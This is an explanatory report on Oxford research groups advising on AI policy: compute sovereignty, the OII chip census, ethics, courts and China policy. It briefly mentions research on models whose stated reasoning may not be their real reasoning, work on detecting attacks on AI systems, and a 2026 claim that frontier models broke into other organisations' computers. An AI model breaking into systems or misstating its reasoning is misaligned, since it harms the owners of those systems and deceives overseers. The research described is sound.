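On 7 July, the day after the briefing, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report, *Science diplomacy* (2026). The MPs warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies and pointed to the American restrictions, according to the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. The Oxford Martin School wrote that the committee's conclusions "closely echo" its own researchers' evidence.

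The briefing almost certainly did not shape them. The committee released the report at one minute past midnight, so its members must have agreed the text before the briefing. Earlier evidence from Oxford played no visible part either. The committee held five public sessions between July 2025 and March 2026, and the witness lists on its *Science diplomacy* inquiry page and in its first *Oral evidence* (2025) session include nobody from the Initiative. The Initiative could have sent one of the more than 50 written submissions, but those were due in April 2025, seven months before the blueprint came out. The committee had also already expressed a similar view in *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report on digital government from 3 June, which called dependence on overseas technology providers a weakness that adversaries could exploit.

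The two pieces of work agree on the problem, but the Oxford researchers proposed a solution for one technology, while the committee mainly asked the government to decide on an approach. The committee's inquiry covered science diplomacy in general, with health, quantum technology and space as its main examples. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the Anthropic order proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). The committee wanted ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the main dependencies and decide which technologies Britain should own, which it should develop with partners and which it could safely buy. Onwurah's summary of the recommendations did not include a joint frontier model.

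Ministers had resisted publishing a list of priorities. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that Keir Starmer, then the outgoing Prime Minister, had said a list would reveal Britain's weaknesses to hostile states. The committee replied that Russia and China probably knew those weaknesses already, while British companies did not know what the government wanted to buy. It suggested sharing sensitive details in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, so that ministers could still publish their general aims.

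On 8 July the science secretary told the committee that she would like Britain to have sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. Trager and Awad had recommended something similar two days earlier, but the government already had its hardware plan and a £500 million programme for British AI companies. The government does not appear to have replied to the committee's report. It usually has two months to do so, but Burnham's government replaced Starmer's and abolished the science department, and the reply to the June report on digital government came only in October, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

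That month the government's Council for Science and Technology advised ministers to maintain access to the best foreign models while building some British capability. It suggested exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services, as Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reported. Such a model would be cheaper than a frontier consortium and easier to start, because Britain could build it alone, but it would probably be less capable.

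In late November David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) that Britain regularly talked to Washington about AI and that the AI Security Institute had strong relationships with developers. He did not mention a guarantee of access or a joint model. A guarantee from Washington would not have covered this case, because Anthropic had made the decision itself.

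## Other Oxford groups working on AI policy

Several other groups at Oxford advise governments on AI. A group at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a social science department that the university founded in 2001 to study digital technology and society, does the research closest to the July 2026 briefing on British computing power. Researchers at the OII began counting the countries that host AI chips almost three years before Trager and Awad spoke to parliamentarians.

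### Counting the countries that host AI chips

The count comes from the Digital Economic Security Lab, which the economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta runs jointly for the OII and Aalto University in Finland. The lab started in 2024 with money from the European Research Council and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL)*. It studies how much countries depend on cross-border digital infrastructure and how that dependence affects their power. Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, had already warned that the compute for large models can be out of reach even for medium-sized states. He wrote that training ChatGPT on a single graphics chip from an ordinary high-end computer would take about 288 years.

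*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was the first attempt to map where cloud companies keep their AI chips. In October 2023 they went through the websites of six American and Chinese providers and listed 187 "cloud regions", clusters of linked data centres that a customer can choose between. For each region they recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips a customer could rent, then sorted countries by the best chip on offer.

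| Category | What the country hosts | Countries | What its government could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | Chips suited to training advanced models | 17, including the United States and China | Which models developers train there |
| Compute South | Only older chips, better suited to running finished models | 13 | Which AI systems run there |
| Compute Desert | No AI chips for rent from these providers | All the rest | Neither |

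Of the 101 regions with AI chips, 27 were in China and 22 in the United States, but most of the Chinese regions offered a chip from 2017. Nvidia's newest chip, the H100, was available in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Britain's two regions with AI chips both belonged to foreign companies, since none of the six providers was British.

American export controls explain why China has older chips, but not why other countries do. The experts Lehdonvirta and his colleagues interviewed thought history mattered too. AI developers first gathered in the United States, so cloud companies put their best chips there, and developers elsewhere could send their training work to America with little loss of speed. Distance matters more when running a finished model. A voice assistant, for example, responds slowly if its server is on another continent. That would explain why the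 older chips are spread more evenly.

The census counts a region with 50 H100s the same as one with 50,000, and providers keep the number of chips in each region secret. The interviewees believed that a count of chips would show an even larger American lead. The UN panel's figures support this view. It estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, compared with only 22 per cent of the regions with AI chips in the census. The census also left out Google's own AI chips.

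A second census, in 2025, added three European providers and recorded who owned the data centres as well as where they were. The researchers found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, ITPro reported. American companies ran 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. Only 26 of the 132 were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 in other countries. If a country must both host the data centres and own the companies that operate them, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have what the researchers call compute sovereignty.

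The two counts are hard to compare. The first found old chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, while the second found AI chips in no South American country except Brazil. Either the providers had withdrawn the old chips or the researchers had stopped counting them.

Trager and Awad drew the same distinction between hosting and control when they estimated that Britain controls 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute. They tried to measure capacity, which is more useful to a minister than a count of regions. But Lehdonvirta and his colleagues published their method, and anyone with a web browser can check it. The Initiative could make its own figures much more persuasive by publishing its method too, ideally with the OII's help.

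The OII method has also gone further into official use than most of the Initiative's proposals. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, turned it into a procedure that the OECD could repeat. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* says the results can help governments find gaps in their infrastructure, but warns against treating the results as a measure of success. The OECD now publishes regularly updated figures. It collects them automatically from the cloud companies' systems and grades each site by whether its best chip can train models, adapt them or only run them.

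The citation shows that the method was adopted, though a table of statistics does not oblige any government to act. Lehdonvirta's earlier work as a consultant to the OECD's working party on AI governance also helped. His professorship at Oxford ended in July 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Vili Lehdonvirta*, so more of this research may come from Finland in future.

### The Institute for Ethics in AI

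The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI and was in dispute with it in its last years, has its own AI institute. The university announced the Institute for Ethics in AI in June 2019, after a donation from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman, and launched it in February 2021, according to the faculty's *Institute for Ethics in AI*. By then the faculty had frozen FHI's hiring, so the dispute cannot have been about AI as a subject.

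Schwarzman's gifts total £185 million, the largest sum in Oxford's history. They paid for a new centre for all the humanities, in which the institute is one tenant, so the total is a poor guide to the institute's budget. The institute's Human-Centered AI Lab is funded separately by the Cosmos Institute, which the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded. Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) describes the lab's aim as turning philosophical concepts into open-source software.

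The Institute for Ethics in AI says its central question is what it means "to be human in the era of AI" and how to build human values into AI systems. The faculty names human rights and democracy as the two foundations of the work. Much of the research is about particular groups of people and the systems they already use. Its *Institute team* lists projects on children's agency, criminal justice, privacy and family life. Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law, has proposed a framework for regulating "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

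Its best-documented policy project is on social care. Care workers had begun to use chatbots for tasks such as drafting care plans, and mistakes in social care can harm people who are unable to complain. Caroline Green, the institute's director of research, brought 150 people, including people who receive care, to Oxford for a summit on the subject, where the minister for social care gave a speech. Green then led a white paper that she and the participants wrote together. The Initiative's workshops have mostly brought together experts and officials, but Green's approach is better suited to social care because people who receive care know things about it that engineers don't. The project shows that the institute can bring people together, but there is no sign yet that the minister acted on the white paper.

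Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who previously directed research at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, became director of the Institute for Ethics in AI for a 12-month term. He wants closer relations with government and business, according to the institute's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute for Ethics in*. The institute and the Initiative do not appear to share any senior staff. The institute is formally linked to the OII through a joint post held by Ekaterina Hertog, a sociologist of the family.

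### AI in the courts

The Blavatnik School of Government is connected to the Initiative through Trager, a senior research fellow at the school. Since 2025 it has housed the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The lawyers Amal Clooney and Philippa Webb founded the institute with the Clooney Foundation for Justice, a charity that gives free legal help to journalists and to women and girls. Microsoft funds the institute and provides technical help.

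The Clooney Foundation for Justice's *CFJ and Oxford University’s Blavatnik School of Government Unite to Harness AI* sets out three areas of joint work: using AI to improve access to justice, holding those behind unlawful cyber operations to account, and protecting human rights in trials. The school does the research and the foundation builds the tools. In Malawi, for example, they are developing a WhatsApp chatbot through which a nurse or teacher could find legal information for a girl facing a forced marriage and put her in touch with a lawyer. Malawi has fewer than 1,000 lawyers for nearly 22 million people.

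The main research product so far is the AI Justice Atlas, a reference work that at its launch covered how courts in 15 jurisdictions use AI and what rules they have for it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *More Information* states that the Atlas covers criminal cases and includes only explicit mentions of AI in official sources. It would miss a judge's undisclosed use of a chatbot to draft a ruling, so it is probably a better guide to the rules than to what happens in court.

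Barez and his colleagues at the Initiative have studied a closely related problem, whether a model's written reasons are the real reasons for its answer. A court that wanted to use AI would need both kinds of research. Its judges could use the Atlas to find out what other courts allow, and they would learn from the research on chain of thought not to accept a model's explanation of a bail recommendation without testing it.

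Microsoft's support creates a conflict of interest, because the company sells AI to governments and the institute encourages courts to use AI. The conflict would matter most if the institute had to judge a Microsoft product, and it matters less for a catalogue of official documents, which other lawyers can check.

### The Oxford China Policy Lab

The Oxford China Policy Lab is the group closest to the Initiative in subject and staff. It studies how to reduce global risks from the rivalry between the United States and China, especially risks from AI. Its co-founder and director, Kayla Blomquist, worked as an American diplomat in China before she came to Oxford. She is a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute and a former fellow of GovAI, according to the institute's *Kayla Blomquist*. As an affiliate of the Initiative, she presented its AI safety report in Paris. The lab helped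 run the 2025 Shanghai workshop on AI emergencies.

The earliest trace of the lab is a $10,000 grant from July 2022, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Oxford China Policy Lab*, a third-party list. The grant came from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) records another grant of $252,000. Tallinn also co-founded that institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so the lab's known funding comes from a small circle of donors with similar concerns.

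The lab publishes briefings and a newsletter, which has also covered how Britain can compete in AI. Its staff and subject overlap so much with the Initiative's research on China that an official who heard the same advice from both should not count it as two independent opinions.

### Coordination across the university

The Oxford Martin School has set up two further programmes that deal with AI. One, announced in September 2024 and led by the cybersecurity professor Sadie Creese, is developing ways to detect attacks on AI systems. Creese said in the School's *New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries and digital pandemic* (2024) that there was no way to tell whether someone had compromised such a system. Detecting attacks is directly relevant to the Initiative's work on verification, because an auditor's certificate means little if an attacker can alter the model unnoticed.

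The other programme collects data on how quickly technologies such as AI and renewable energy improve and spread, with support from Our World in Data, a research website. The Oxford Martin School (2025) chose it as one of four programmes from more than 60 proposals. Good forecasts would help people set compute thresholds that will not be obsolete in two years.

In November 2025 the university appointed Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist and the principal of Jesus College, to coordinate its AI research. His tasks include mapping each department's work, presenting it to policymakers and preparing large funding bids, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford Research*. The university's four academic divisions fund the post with help from the John Fell Fund, which supports research at Oxford. The announcement mentions the Initiative,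 the Institute for Ethics in AI and the Blavatnik project, but it neither requires them to agree on policy nor gives Shadbolt authority over them.

Shadbolt already has a more direct route to ministers. He belongs to the Council for Science and Technology, which in October 2026 advised the government to explore a publicly governed British AI model. His seat is similar to the placements the Initiative has had in Brussels and has the same limitation, because the council gives its advice jointly. He also helped to create the Institute for Ethics in AI and still has a senior post there.

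### How the groups compare

| Group | Harms it mostly studies | Known funders | Officials it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Initiative | Future harms from frontier AI | Open Philanthropy, Oxford Martin School | EU AI Office, British government and Parliament, summit hosts, UN agencies |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Present harms to rights, privacy and care | Schwarzman (its building), Cosmos Institute (one lab) | British ministers and peers |
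| OII compute studies | Present inequality between countries | European Research Council, Dieter Schwarz Foundation | OECD |
| Institute of Technology and Justice | Present harms in courts and from cyber operations | Microsoft | Justice officials, UNESCO |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Future harms from great-power rivalry | Future of Life Institute, Tallinn | Officials who deal with China and the United States |

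The two groups that concentrate on future risks depend on philanthropists who worry about those risks. It is hard to tell whether the concern or the funding came first, because donors look for researchers who share their concerns and researchers apply to donors who will understand them. The other groups' funders have interests too, since Microsoft sells AI and McCord made his career in it. The compute studies have the largest known component of public funding. Lehdonvirta's Oxford profile lists his recent funders in rough order of importance, while the Initiative publishes less about its funders.

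The groups also deal with different parts of government. The minister for social care spoke at Green's summit, and the Attorney General welcomed the institute on technology and justice, while the Initiative's contacts are mainly with people responsible for technology and foreign policy. Ministers in different departments may therefore get different impressions of what Oxford researchers think about AI. Shadbolt's maps of the university's research could give officials a fuller picture, if they use them.

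### Present harms and frontier risk

Green has explained her priorities by saying that unless developers build in care and fairness, "we will scale our blind spots". Her remark points to a weakness in rules that apply only to frontier models, though she was not attacking research on frontier risk. Suppose a council uses a small model to rank 5,000 requests a year for home care, and the model wrongly puts 2 per cent of them at the bottom because the applicants write poor English. A hundred people a year would then wait too long for help. If training took 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, no rule based on that threshold would apply to the model, and an AI safety institute would have little reason to test it.

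Researchers on frontier risk usually answer that they never meant their rules to cover such cases. Velasco and colleagues, for example, would leave these cases to the bodies that deal with AI in general. This is a fair legal answer, because a council that discriminates is breaking the law whatever the size of its model. It is less convincing about attention and money, because a minister has time for only a few AI problems and, as far as is publicly known, Green's project has received no grant on the scale of the Initiative's.

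Lehdonvirta and his colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that not every country can use compute governance, the frontier researchers' favourite tool. They cite work by Trager and Osborne on compute governance and accept that it could be powerful. But they write that the poorer countries in the Compute Desert "have few prospects for making use of compute ...". A regulator in Malawi, for example, cannot order a data centre in Virginia to keep records.

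Trager's plan to certify countries offers a partial answer, because a country without chips could still refuse to import AI from uncertified countries. The refusal would matter only if many importers acted together, since few developers would change their practices to keep the Malawian market. Poorer countries would also need a say in the standards. The OII researchers have the stronger argument on this point, but it is a reason to share control of compute governance more widely rather than give it up.

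The division between present and future harms is less clear than when most of these groups began. In 2026 frontier models broke into other organisations' computers, and an American order cut off British users overnight, so some of the Initiative's future risks are now present ones. Some of the philosophers also work on long-term questions. Emma Curran, who lectures in the same faculty and is on the institute's staff list, studies what people owe to those who will live in the far future, which was one of FHI's central subjects.
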